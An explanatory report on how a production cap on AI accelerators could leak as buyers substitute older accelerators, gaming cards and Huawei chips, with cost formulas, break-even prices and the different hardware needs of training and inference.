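# Substitution toward uncapped hardware when leading AI chips become scarce

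## What a cap on AI chips would cover and what it would leave out

An AI accelerator is a chip made mainly for the arithmetic behind AI models. Developers use accelerators for training, which sets a model's internal numbers from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. The usual example is the H100, from the US company Nvidia. Training the most capable models takes thousands of these chips, which are expensive and can be made in very few factories. People who want governments to slow AI development, or at least to know who is doing it, have therefore often proposed starting with the chips.

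A cap on AI chips would be a binding limit on the number of chips, or the total computing capacity, that manufacturers may produce in a given period. It would restrict annual output but not the installed stock of chips already in use. A limit on what developers may do with chips is a separate measure. Under the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would agree not to develop AI systems above a set amount of computing power, but factories could still make as many chips as they could sell.

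Any cap on production needs a boundary, a rule that decides which hardware counts toward it. Drawing one is difficult because almost every modern processor can do the arithmetic of an AI model at some speed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that there "isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, a large difference but still one of degree. A wide boundary would cover game consoles and ordinary servers, while a narrow one would leave out hardware on which people can do real AI work. If demand moves to that hardware, the cap has a leak, meaning usable AI computing capacity outside the boundary.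 A graphics card in a teenager's gaming computer isn't a leak, but it becomes one if a company puts it in a rack to run a chatbot because H100s are too expensive.

No cap on AI chip production is in force as of late November 2026. Governments are arguing about who may buy leading chips, and the newest measures don't limit how many are made. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres and began to require export licences for Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week, and their AI agreement concerns human involvement in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. CNA's *Warm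 embrace, fragile truce* noted that China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips. Another accord that month, under the US-led Pax Silica initiative, runs counter to a cap because, as Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes, it includes commitments to protect the AI supply chain and make it more resilient.

### The parts of an AI chip

Buyers use "chip" for an assembly of several components, and a substitute can match a leading accelerator on one component but fall far short on another.

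The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. AI models consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, so an accelerator's die has circuitry dedicated to that operation. How much circuitry fits on a die depends on the process node, the generation of the manufacturing process. The industry names nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. Most AI chips come from versions of the five-nanometre node of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and probably only two or three plants can run that node, according to notes to the version of MIRI's treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that those plants need to print the finest patterns onto silicon.

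A logic die can process data only as fast as the data reaches it. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data much faster than ordinary memory could. A chip's memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read from its memory each second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and two or three companies dominate HBM production. Advanced packaging joins the stacks to the logic die with dense wiring inside a shared package, and it needs its own specialised factory lines. A manufacturer without HBM or packaging capacity cannot make leading accelerators, even if it has plenty of logic dies.

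The last part is the interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data while working on one task. Chips training a large model together must share results constantly, whereas inference can send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference to limit training. In their example, 128 chips keep fast links to one another, but their connection to the outside is so slow that it can carry the text of answers but not the updates a larger training run would need. The interconnect also matters for substitution, because many cheap cards with slow links can have a high total speed and still be poorly suited to training a large model.

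### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Adding up the capacity of different kinds of hardware requires a common unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is that much computing capacity, whatever hardware supplies it, so ten chips with a peak of 98.9 TFLOP/s each make one H100e.

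US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), and Scher and colleagues adopt the same formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The formula multiplies by 2 because a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The formula excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. Including the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. For example, a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths.

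Regulatory limits stated in TPP are easier to understand when converted into H100s. The November 2026 rule covers data centres that can provide more than 12 million TPP. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is about 750 H100 or H200 chips. An earlier US rule, the "diffusion" framework of January 2025, gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* put at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Commerce Department never enforced that framework and has now rescinded it.

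Both units measure only peak arithmetic speed. The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, has larger and faster memory, but TechCrunch counts the two chips as equal in its estimate. Scher and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider memory and other properties less important for training than operations per second. US regulators consider memory bandwidth as well as speed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export controls, opened case-by-case licensing for China to chips with a TPP below 21,000, about 1.3 H100e, and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

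### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed published proposal for international control of AI hardware came from MIRI's Technical Governance Team in November 2025. MIRI believes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would most likely be catastrophic if anyone built it with present methods. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent that, and each would have a veto on its Executive Council.

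The main limits are on training. The coalition would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 total FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ceiling is low by current standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. To make the limits verifiable, states would bring existing groups of chips above 16 H100e into declared facilities. They would also track new chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation, and would halt AI chip production at any plant where inspectors could not track the chips. Since better algorithms and chips would erode the limits over time, the draft restricts research into both.

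The proposal would generally let factories go on making AI chips under supervision, with no cap on output, so that the world keeps the benefit of them. Scher and colleagues considered closing the factories and even destroying existing chips. They grant that this would make a defector take longer to build a superintelligence, but doubt that the delay is worth the loss of useful AI services. The notes on the book's website include a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and preventing smuggling prove infeasible. Such a ban would be a cap of zero, but it would still need a boundary between AI chips and other chips, because inspectors would have to confirm that the factories were making only non-AI chips.

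The draft's method for dealing with the lack of a clear line between AI chips and other chips would be of limited help to a cap. Scher and colleagues assess groups of chips instead of classifying each one. They would monitor any set of connected chips that could train or run AI and whose total capacity exceeds the threshold, whatever the label on the chips. That works once hardware is in a building, but a cap on production has to classify each chip at the factory, before anyone knows whether it will be used alone in a desktop computer or alongside a thousand others. The draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nanometres or finer and says that AI chips "may" include repurposed hardware, but it leaves the precise definition to an annex that does not yet exist. The notes on the website offer a practical test for now, based on large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication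 circuits, but warn that designs would change.

### How buyers and manufacturers would respond

Suppose a leading accelerator costs $30,000, which is close to what an H100 cost in 2025. A weaker card outside the cap costs $12,000, including the extra electricity and engineering it requires, and does a quarter of the useful work. (The figures for the weaker card are invented.) Replacing one leading chip takes four of these cards, which cost $48,000 in total, so a company buys the leading chip. If a cap then cuts supply and buyers bid up the leading chip's price, it remains the better purchase until it reaches $48,000. Above that price, the weaker cards are cheaper for the same amount of work.

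In practice, uncapped hardware will not replace all the capacity that a cap removes. Some work cannot run on four weak cards at any price, because the model does not fit in their memory or the links between them are too slow. Other companies will also turn to weak cards, so the price of those cards will rise too, and some buyers will do without the lost capacity.

Existing hardware can replace some of the AI capacity lost to a cap. This is the quickest response, since nobody has to build anything, and a production cap does not restrict it. It is also easy to overcount. If one AI company sells its old accelerators to another, the world's total AI capacity stays the same. Capacity grows only when the hardware would otherwise have been scrapped, left idle or used for something else. Scher and colleagues, who are concerned with unmonitored chips, argue that existing chips will still matter after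 new ones greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

Manufacturers can also make more of the uncapped products they already sell. This adds capacity every year, whereas the existing stock is fixed and wears out. A cap might make the extra production easier by freeing silicon, memory and packaging lines that leading accelerators would have used. How much that helps depends on which component is scarce. The maker of a gaming card that does not take HBM cannot use spare HBM, but may be able to use spare capacity at TSMC.

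The slowest response, and probably the hardest to forecast, is to design new chips that fall just outside the boundary. Their design would depend on how regulators had drawn it. A limit on peak speed per chip would favour chips slightly below the limit with as much memory and interconnect as possible, which customers could then buy in greater numbers. A cap on the number of chips, regardless of capacity, would push manufacturers to pack more into each one. Regulators can redraw the boundary later, as the United States did when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced chip criteria that were a year old, but this doesn't recover the chips already sold. MIRI's draft would ban research into "more performant or more efficient AI chips", but it is unclear whether that wording covers a deliberately slower design.

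### Why an export control is a different experiment

Nobody has tried a global cap, so most of what is known about buyers who cannot get leading chips comes from US export controls on China. Export controls restrict one set of customers while factories keep producing chips for everyone else, so the restricted buyers can still use leading chips in other countries. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said, citing the White House, that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. A global cap would narrow this option considerably, because companies could rent leading chips abroad only by taking them from other users.

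A global cap would also affect prices differently from restrictions on China alone. When only Chinese buyers need substitutes, older accelerators and gaming cards stay comparatively cheap because most customers in the world market are content with leading chips. Under a global cap, buyers everywhere would want the same substitutes at once and would pay more for them, so evidence from China may overstate how readily a single buyer could switch. But manufacturers would have far more reason to expand uncapped production than one restricted country can give them, so the same evidence may understate the leakage to uncapped hardware.

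Chinese purchases also reflect policy on both sides. The H200 is the best chip that China may buy under licence, and The Straits Times reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" for it to China's effort to build its own chip industry. A buyer who turns down a better chip for that reason tells us little about break-even prices. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* describes a US condition that limits exports of these chips to China to 50% of the amount sold to US customers, so if US sales doubled, the permitted exports would double too.

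## What a useful training operation costs on leading, older and consumer hardware

The earlier example, in which a $12,000 card did a quarter of a leading chip's work, used invented numbers. Real ones are harder to find. Manufacturers publish peak speeds and sellers quote prices, but a developer wants to know what finished training costs, which also depends on electricity, buildings, software and how long the chip lasts. Some of these factors change which hardware is cheapest.

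### The cost formula

An effective training FLOP is an operation that advances training as much as one done in a single well-connected cluster. On any chip, its cost is:

cost per effective training FLOP = (purchase + network + hosting + electricity) ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × splitting factor)

The costs and the seconds in use both run over the chip's whole working life.

The purchase cost includes the chip and its share of the server. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, cites an estimate that a complete server with eight H100s, including networking components, sells for about 38% more than the eight chips alone. The calculations below therefore add 38% to every chip's price to cover the server and networking. This is probably too little for a cluster of many thousands of chips, which needs more switches and cables between its servers.

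Hosting covers the building, cooling plant and staff. Its cost grows mainly with the power the hardware draws, and the calculations assume $1,500 per kilowatt per year. The electricity cost is that power multiplied by the hours in use and the price per kilowatt-hour, assumed to be 10 cents. A chip's rated power is too low for these calculations because it leaves out supporting equipment. According to *NVIDIA B300*, a page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the chip draws up to 1.2 kilowatts by itself but about 1.9 kilowatts with its share of the host processor, network cards and cooling. The calculations apply the same ratio to Nvidia's other chips.

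Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. A chip in use 80% of the time for four years runs for about 28,000 hours, or 100 million seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves. It can't be read from a datasheet because it depends on the model, the links between chips and especially the software. In an inference example from Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip under one serving program and 9,228 under another. The calculations start by assuming 40% utilisation for every chip. This makes hardware with immature software or slow links look better than it is, and the assumption changes later.

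The splitting factor is 1 when all the chips work in one well-connected cluster. If developers spread a run over several sites with slow connections, the sites may exchange results only occasionally, so each one trains on a slightly outdated copy of the model between exchanges. The chips' utilisation still looks normal, but some of their operations contribute less to training. A factor of 0.8 means a fifth of the work is lost this way.

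### Prices and specifications of six chips

Peak speeds are comparable only in the same number format. For its RTX 5090 gaming card, Nvidia publishes figures ranging from 3,352 trillion operations per second for 4-bit numbers down to 209.5 trillion for AI arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. The higher figure includes the speed gained by skipping zeros. The lower one excludes that gain and is based on keeping running totals at 32-bit precision, as developers normally do in training. All speeds in the table follow the same convention as the lower figure.

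| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | All-in power (kW) | Purchase price | Purchase price per TFLOP/s | Full cost over four years | Full cost per 10^21 effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 1.90 | $40,000 | $18 | $71,900 | $790 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 1.11 | $27,000 | $27 | $47,000 | $1,180 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 2.04 | 0.63 | $10,000 | $32 | $19,400 | $1,540 |
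| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 165 | 1.01 | 0.71 | $1,600 (placeholder) | $10 | $8,500 | $1,270 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 210 | 1.79 | 0.91 | $2,000 (launch price) | $10 | $10,800 | $1,280 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 486 | 4.0 | 1.56 | $20,000 (assumed) | $41 | $41,400 | $2,110 |

The B300 represents leading chips because Nvidia still describes the newer Rubin's specifications as preliminary. The version of the B300 in Nvidia's large racks is about 11% faster at 16-bit precision but draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on AI hardware. The specifications for the H100 and the 80-gigabyte A100 come from Nvidia's datasheets.

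Huawei sells the Ascend 950DT in several speed grades. The table uses 486 TFLOP/s and 1.56 kilowatts per chip, based on Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*, which lists a 64-chip cabinet at 31,100 TFLOP/s and about 100 kilowatts. The eight-chip machine in Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* works out to 425 TFLOP/s per chip, and Lockwood reports 547 TFLOP/s for the top grade.

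The prices are much less certain than the speeds. Epoch AI's figure of roughly $40,000 for a B300 covers only the chip. eSaiTech's sales listing, *NVIDIA HGX B300 GPU Servers*, starts at $460,000 for an eight-chip server, or $57,500 per chip. The 38% rule gives $55,200, which is reasonably close. For the H100, IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a consultancy's guide updated in October 2026, reports quotes of $27,000 to $40,000. The table uses the low end because Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The A100's $10,000 price is from 2023, and a used one may well cost less now.

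The RTX 5090's $1,999 is its January 2025 launch price, as given in The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. Current retail prices may be very different. The RTX 4090's $1,600 is the price at which it would offer about as much speed per dollar as the 5090, not a market price. Huawei's chip has no authoritative public price, and Epoch AI assumes $20,000. As a rough check, Lockwood lists Huawei's previous large system at $8.2 million for 384 chips, or about $21,400 per chip including the rest of the system, so the assumed price is plausible, though perhaps a little high for a bare chip.

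The RTX 5090 gaming card costs little more than half as much as a B300 to buy per unit of speed, but about 60% more once four years of hosting and electricity are included. Those running costs make up roughly three quarters of the 5090's total but less than a quarter of the B300's, because a buyer has to house and power almost eleven 5090s to match the speed of one B300. Training DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost an estimated $2.4 million on B300s, $3.8 million on 5090s and $6.3 million on Ascend 950DTs. The last two estimates hold only if those chips could do the job at 40% utilisation.

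These totals leave out the cost of capital, meaning the interest on the money spent. The B300's total comes to $2.05 for every hour of the four years. SemiAnalysis, which includes the cost of capital, puts the cost of ownership at $2.26 an hour for the largest cloud companies and $3.00 at the top of its range.

### At what price the B300 loses its advantage

In the earlier example, the weaker cards became the cheaper choice once the leading chip passed $48,000, its break-even price. On purchase price alone, the formula is:

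break-even price = price of the substitute × (speed of the leading chip ÷ speed of the substitute)

Epoch AI compares the B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 4 bits, where the B300 reaches 13,500 TFLOP/s and the Ascend 2,000. Because the B300 is 6.75 times as fast, its price would have to rise to $135,000, about 3.4 times its present level, before the two chips cost the same per TFLOP/s.

At 16-bit speeds, the ratio falls to 4.6 and the break-even price to about $93,000, or $82,000 for Huawei's top grade. Whether these lower figures apply depends on how developers train. Nvidia has put most of its recent effort into short number formats. According to SemiAnalysis, the B300 is 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor at 4 bits and no faster at 16. Nvidia also lists a separate 4-bit training speed for Rubin, almost nine times its 16-bit speed. If training moves to 4 bits, leading chips will become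 harder to replace, and a cap would have to raise their price further before anyone switched to Huawei.

The comparison is very different for work limited by how fast a chip can read memory. The B300 reads 8 terabytes per second, and the 950DT reads 4 at half the price, so Epoch AI finds that both provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar. The break-even price for the B300 is therefore its current price of $40,000. The RTX 5090 is better value than the B300 if the model fits in its 32 gigabytes of memory. Over four years, including power and hosting, it costs about $6,000 per terabyte per second, compared with $9,000 for the B300.

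Counting the full cost of training raises the break-even price of a leading chip, because replacing it with several weaker chips also takes more servers, hosting and electricity. Matching one B300 at 16 bits takes 4.6 Ascend 950DTs, which draw 7.2 kilowatts instead of 1.9. Over four years, the Ascends cost $191,000 including servers, hosting and electricity. Those extras come to about $32,000 for a B300, so the price of the chip itself would have to quadruple, to about $160,000, for the two options to cost the same.

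The table below gives the B300 price at which a useful 16-bit training operation costs the same on the B300 as on each substitute. Each of the last three columns changes one assumption behind the full-cost figure.

| Substitute | Purchase price only | Full cost | Electricity at 20 cents | Substitute at 20% utilisation | Substitute's price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $61,000 | $75,000 | $77,000 | $182,000 | $136,000 |
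| RTX 5090 | $21,000 | $84,000 | $106,000 | $199,000 | $105,000 |
| A100 | $72,000 | $108,000 | $115,000 | $248,000 | $180,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | $93,000 | $160,000 | $174,000 | $351,000 | $252,000 |

The H100 is the closest substitute on full cost, but it is also an AI accelerator, so a cap would almost certainly count new ones. Its break-even price is therefore more relevant to trade in existing H100s than to substitution toward uncapped hardware. The ranking of the other chips depends heavily on whether a gaming card can reach 40% utilisation.

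### Electricity, utilisation and scarcity

Higher electricity prices favour efficient chips. An increase from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $60 to the cost of 10^21 effective FLOP on the B300 and $300 on the RTX 5090. Below roughly 6 cents, the 5090 becomes cheaper to use than the H100 if both achieve the same utilisation, but the B300 remains cheaper than either.

Hosting affects the cost more than the electricity price does. Someone who runs a 5090 in a spare room pays no data-centre fee, so the card's low purchase price is an advantage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it then costs about $630 per 10^21 effective FLOP, less than a hosted B300. But a room holds only a handful of cards, and a company that wants thousands has to pay for a building.

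Halving any chip's utilisation almost doubles its cost per useful operation, with a small saving because a waiting chip draws less power. Utilisation is most uncertain for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's less mature software to keep its chips further below their peak than Nvidia's, but gives no measured figure for the gap. It reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. If the 950DT reached 30% utilisation and the B300 reached 40%, the break-even price would rise from $160,000 to about $223,000. Huawei's software may well improve, partly because export controls push Chinese developers to work on it, and that would lower the break-even price again.

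The calculations so far have assumed that substitutes keep their present prices, but a cap would raise them. Suppose the B300 rises to $100,000. An AI company could then pay up to about $3,500 for an RTX 5090 before the B300 became the better buy, assuming 40% utilisation for both. Companies would bid against gamers and one another until the card's price approached that level. If the 5090 reached only 20% utilisation, its hosting, server and electricity alone would cost more than the equivalent share of a B300, so the company would be better off with the B300 even if the card were free.

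Doubling the price of a 5090 raises its full cost by less than a fifth, while doubling the price of an H100 raises its full cost by more than half. If both prices doubled, the 5090 would have the lower full cost at equal utilisation. A shortage could therefore push buyers toward cheap cards that use a lot of power, even though their prices were also rising.

There is some evidence of scarcity pricing even without a cap. IntuitionLabs reports rental indexes for 10 October 2026 of $6.71 an hour for a B300 and $2.82 for an H100. That is $2.98 and $2.85 an hour per 1,000 TFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, so a company that rents its chips pays about the same on either and has already reached the break-even point between them. The B300's rent is more than twice SemiAnalysis' highest estimate of the cost of owning one. The purchase figures in the tables therefore apply to a buyer who can get a B300 for $40,000,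 and many apparently cannot. The ratio between the two rents almost exactly matches the ratio between the chips' memory bandwidths. That may be a coincidence, or many renters may be running models and care more about bandwidth than peak speed.

Scarcity has gone further in China, where a crackdown on smuggling nearly doubled the price of a B300 server to about 7 million yuan ($1 million), according to the Reuters report *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The US list price was around $550,000 (The Next Web, 2026). The Chinese price works out to $125,000 for each of the eight chips, server included. On the same basis, the Ascend 950DT breaks even at a B300 price of about $175,000, so the B300 would still have been cheaper for 16-bit training. This is only an indication, since Huawei had not yet begun to ship the 950DT in April 2026 and grey-market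 prices also reflect legal risk. An H100 at $27,000 would have been far cheaper than the B300 for this work, but Chinese companies could not buy H100s freely either.

### Gaming cards in large training runs

A training run that needs 10,000 B300s would need about 107,000 RTX 5090s to reach the same peak speed. The gaming cards would draw 98 megawatts instead of 19, and ten times as many parts could fail mid-run. These figures don't account for any loss of utilisation.

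Eleven 5090s have more memory in total than one B300, but it is divided among separate cards. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter (each of the numbers that training adjusts), so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 1,100 gigabytes. That fits on five B300s inside one server, but it takes 35 of the 5090s, spread across several machines, and the cards have to exchange intermediate results at every step. B300s in the same server exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia, while a 5090 has only the standard PCIe connection to its host computer, which Nvidia rates at 128 gigabytes per second.

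If a card spends as long waiting for data as calculating, its utilisation halves. At 20% instead of 40%, the RTX 5090 costs about $2,550 per 10^21 effective FLOP, more than an Ascend 950DT that stays at 40%. If the owner also spread the cards over several sites and lost a fifth of the work to splitting, the cost would reach $3,200, four times that of the B300. Faster networks would recover some of the loss, but paying for them would use up the saving from buying cheaper cards. The 38% rule allows only $760 per card for servers and network, and every additional $1,000 per card adds about $120 to the cost at 40% utilisation.

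If a model is small enough to train on a single card, the links between cards don't matter, utilisation can be as good as on a data-centre chip, and a developer can run a hundred separate experiments on a hundred cards.

People who already own the hardware can ignore its purchase price and count only the running costs and the resale value they give up by keeping it. Hosting and electricity for an A100 already in a data centre cost about $440 per 10^21 effective FLOP, just over half the full cost of the same computation on a new B300. As long as the A100's resale value is low, its owner has good reason to keep it running, even though almost nobody would buy a new one at $10,000 while B300s cost $40,000.

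## Why inference moves to weaker hardware more easily than frontier training

Most of the break-even prices above compare chips by calculation speed, which is the right comparison only when calculation limits overall speed. When a model answers a request, reading data from memory usually takes far longer than calculating, and weaker chips trail leading ones by less in memory speed than in calculation speed.

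### Two limits on a chip's speed

Suppose a job performs F operations and reads B bytes from memory, on a chip that can do P operations and read W bytes each second. The calculating takes at least F ÷ P seconds and the reading at least B ÷ W seconds. A well-written program does both at once, so the slower of the two decides how long the job takes. The highest speed the chip can reach is therefore:

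highest speed = the smaller of P and W × (F ÷ B)

The ratio F ÷ B is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. The two limits are equal when the intensity is P ÷ W, which *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calls the chip's machine balance. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its balance is 295 operations per byte. The chip leaves some of its arithmetic circuits idle on jobs with a lower intensity and some of its memory bandwidth unused on jobs with a higher one.

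The table applies this to the 16-bit speeds and bandwidths given earlier for the six chips.

| Chip | Machine balance (operations per byte) | Arithmetic speed as a share of the B300's | Memory bandwidth as a share of the B300's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 281 | 100% | 100% |
| Nvidia H100 | 295 | 44% | 42% |
| Nvidia A100 | 153 | 14% | 26% |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 163 | 7% | 13% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 117 | 9% | 22% |
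| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 122 | 22% | 50% |

As a fraction of the B300's, every substitute's memory bandwidth is about twice its arithmetic speed, except for the H100. This is partly because arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth from one generation to the next, as *Compression Trinity* (2026) observes of the step from the A100 to the H100. Older accelerators have therefore fallen less far behind on work that consists mostly of reading from memory.

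Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, is limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth. The chip reads each parameter once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so it does many calculations for each byte it reads from memory.

### One answer at a time

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To write each token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses and do about two operations with each. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so decoding for one user takes about one operation per byte read. An H100 can do hundreds of times as many operations in the time it takes to read a byte from memory.

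The highest decode speed for one user is therefore easy to calculate:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained from the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. Its 16-bit weights take up 62 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading the weights takes 18.5 milliseconds per token, which limits the chip to at most 54 tokens per second for one user. The arithmetic for each token would take only 0.06 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip with half the arithmetic speed and the same memory could therefore serve that user just as fast.

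Measurements on real hardware also support this. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that when an H200's processor runs at a lower clock speed, prefill slows down, but the main calculations in decode are still limited by memory, as they were before.

Developers can shrink a model by storing its weights in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model takes up about 15.5 gigabytes and fits on one gaming card. One user can then get at most 516 tokens per second on a B300, 258 on an Ascend 950DT, 132 on an A100 and 115 on an RTX 5090. Real programs run slower than this, but even half the RTX 5090's maximum is much faster than anyone reads.

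Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights count in the formula. They determine how fast the model runs, but the hardware must have enough memory to hold all the weights. Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, has 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* At 8 bits per parameter, the chips running it would have to hold 2,000 gigabytes but read only 288 gigabytes per token.

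### Many users at once

Serving one user at a time leaves most of an expensive chip's computing capacity unused, so companies process requests in batches. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for the next token of every user in the batch, so the intensity (computation per byte read) rises in proportion to the number of users. If it had to read only the weights, an H100 running a 16-bit model would balance computation with memory bandwidth at about 295 users.

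But each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the chip reads for every new token and users cannot share. As conversations get longer, the caches account for more of the data read, and adding users no longer raises the intensity. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that Llama-3-70B's intensity on an H100 is between six and more than two hundred times below the chip's balance across a range of batch sizes and conversation lengths, and concludes that memory limits decode in every case that matters. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, finds that arithmetic matters more. Its decode chip, which has less arithmetic capacity than an H100, was slower than a simulated H100 at a batch size of 256.

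Batching also works better on chips with plenty of memory, because each additional user's cache needs room. If each cache takes up an assumed 1 gigabyte, an RTX 5090 running the 4-bit model above has room for 16 users. It reads 31.5 gigabytes for each round of tokens, completes 57 rounds per second and produces about 910 tokens per second in total. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and room for 272 users. It produces about 7,600 tokens per second in total, although each user receives only 28 of them.

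The B300 does 8.3 times as much decoding as the 5090, which falls between its 4.5-fold advantage in bandwidth and its almost 11-fold advantage in arithmetic. At the four-year costs calculated earlier, a token costs about 25% more on the 5090, whereas a training operation costs about 60% more even at equal utilisation. The B300 loses its cost advantage at a price of $84,000 for training, but at about $58,000 for this kind of decoding.

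For companies that rent B300s, RTX 5090 gaming cards may already be a less expensive way to run inference. At the launch price, spread over four years, the 5090s needed to match one B300 cost about $2.60 an hour, while a B300 rented for $6.71 an hour in October 2026. This comparison somewhat favors the gaming cards, since they may now sell for well above the launch price and their owner has to keep them busy. It also applies only to models that fit on one card.

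Prefill restores much of the leading chip's advantage. Because the whole prompt is available at the start, the chip can process all its tokens together and use each weight thousands of times after reading it once. A 4,000-token prompt takes the example model about 0.1 seconds on a B300 at peak speed and 1.2 seconds on an RTX 5090. *SPAD* notes exceptions at both extremes, because a 64-token prompt allows little reuse and very long prompts also put more pressure on memory. A service that reads long documents and writes short answers will therefore suit weak hardware less well than one that writes long answers to short questions. A company can also run prefill and decode on different machines, and Huawei makes separate chips for the two stages, but the company then has to send each conversation's cache across the network.

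### Why requests can go to separate machines

Inference requests from different users are independent. A company can put a copy of the model on each of a thousand cards and send every request to whichever card is free, and the cards never need to communicate. The outside connection can be slow, since 115 tokens per second is only about half a kilobyte of text per second. Old and new chips can work side by side, each at its own speed. If a card fails, only the users it was serving have to resend their requests.

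This stops being true when a single copy of the model does not fit on one chip. Llama 4 Behemoth at 8 bits would need at least 7 B300s or 63 RTX 5090s just to hold the weights, and those chips would have to exchange results for every token. The 5090s would do so over the same slow connections that hurt their performance in training. So gaming cards are good substitutes for serving small and medium-sized models but poor ones for the largest. Even so, serving the largest models requires only tens of chips to work together, while a frontier pretraining run can involve tens of thousands.

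### Keeping thousands of chips in step

At every step of pretraining, each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which every parameter should change. The groups then average their gradients and update their copies of the model, so they all start the next step with the same parameters. No group can move on until every group has finished the current step.

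A developer cannot avoid making many sequential updates by putting all the text into a few enormous batches. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, a larger batch adds very little to what the model learns in each update. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million tokens, which required at least 235,000 updates. For a hypothetical run on 2,000 trillion tokens, Epoch AI estimates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens and about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the chips would have to complete an update every 4.8 seconds.

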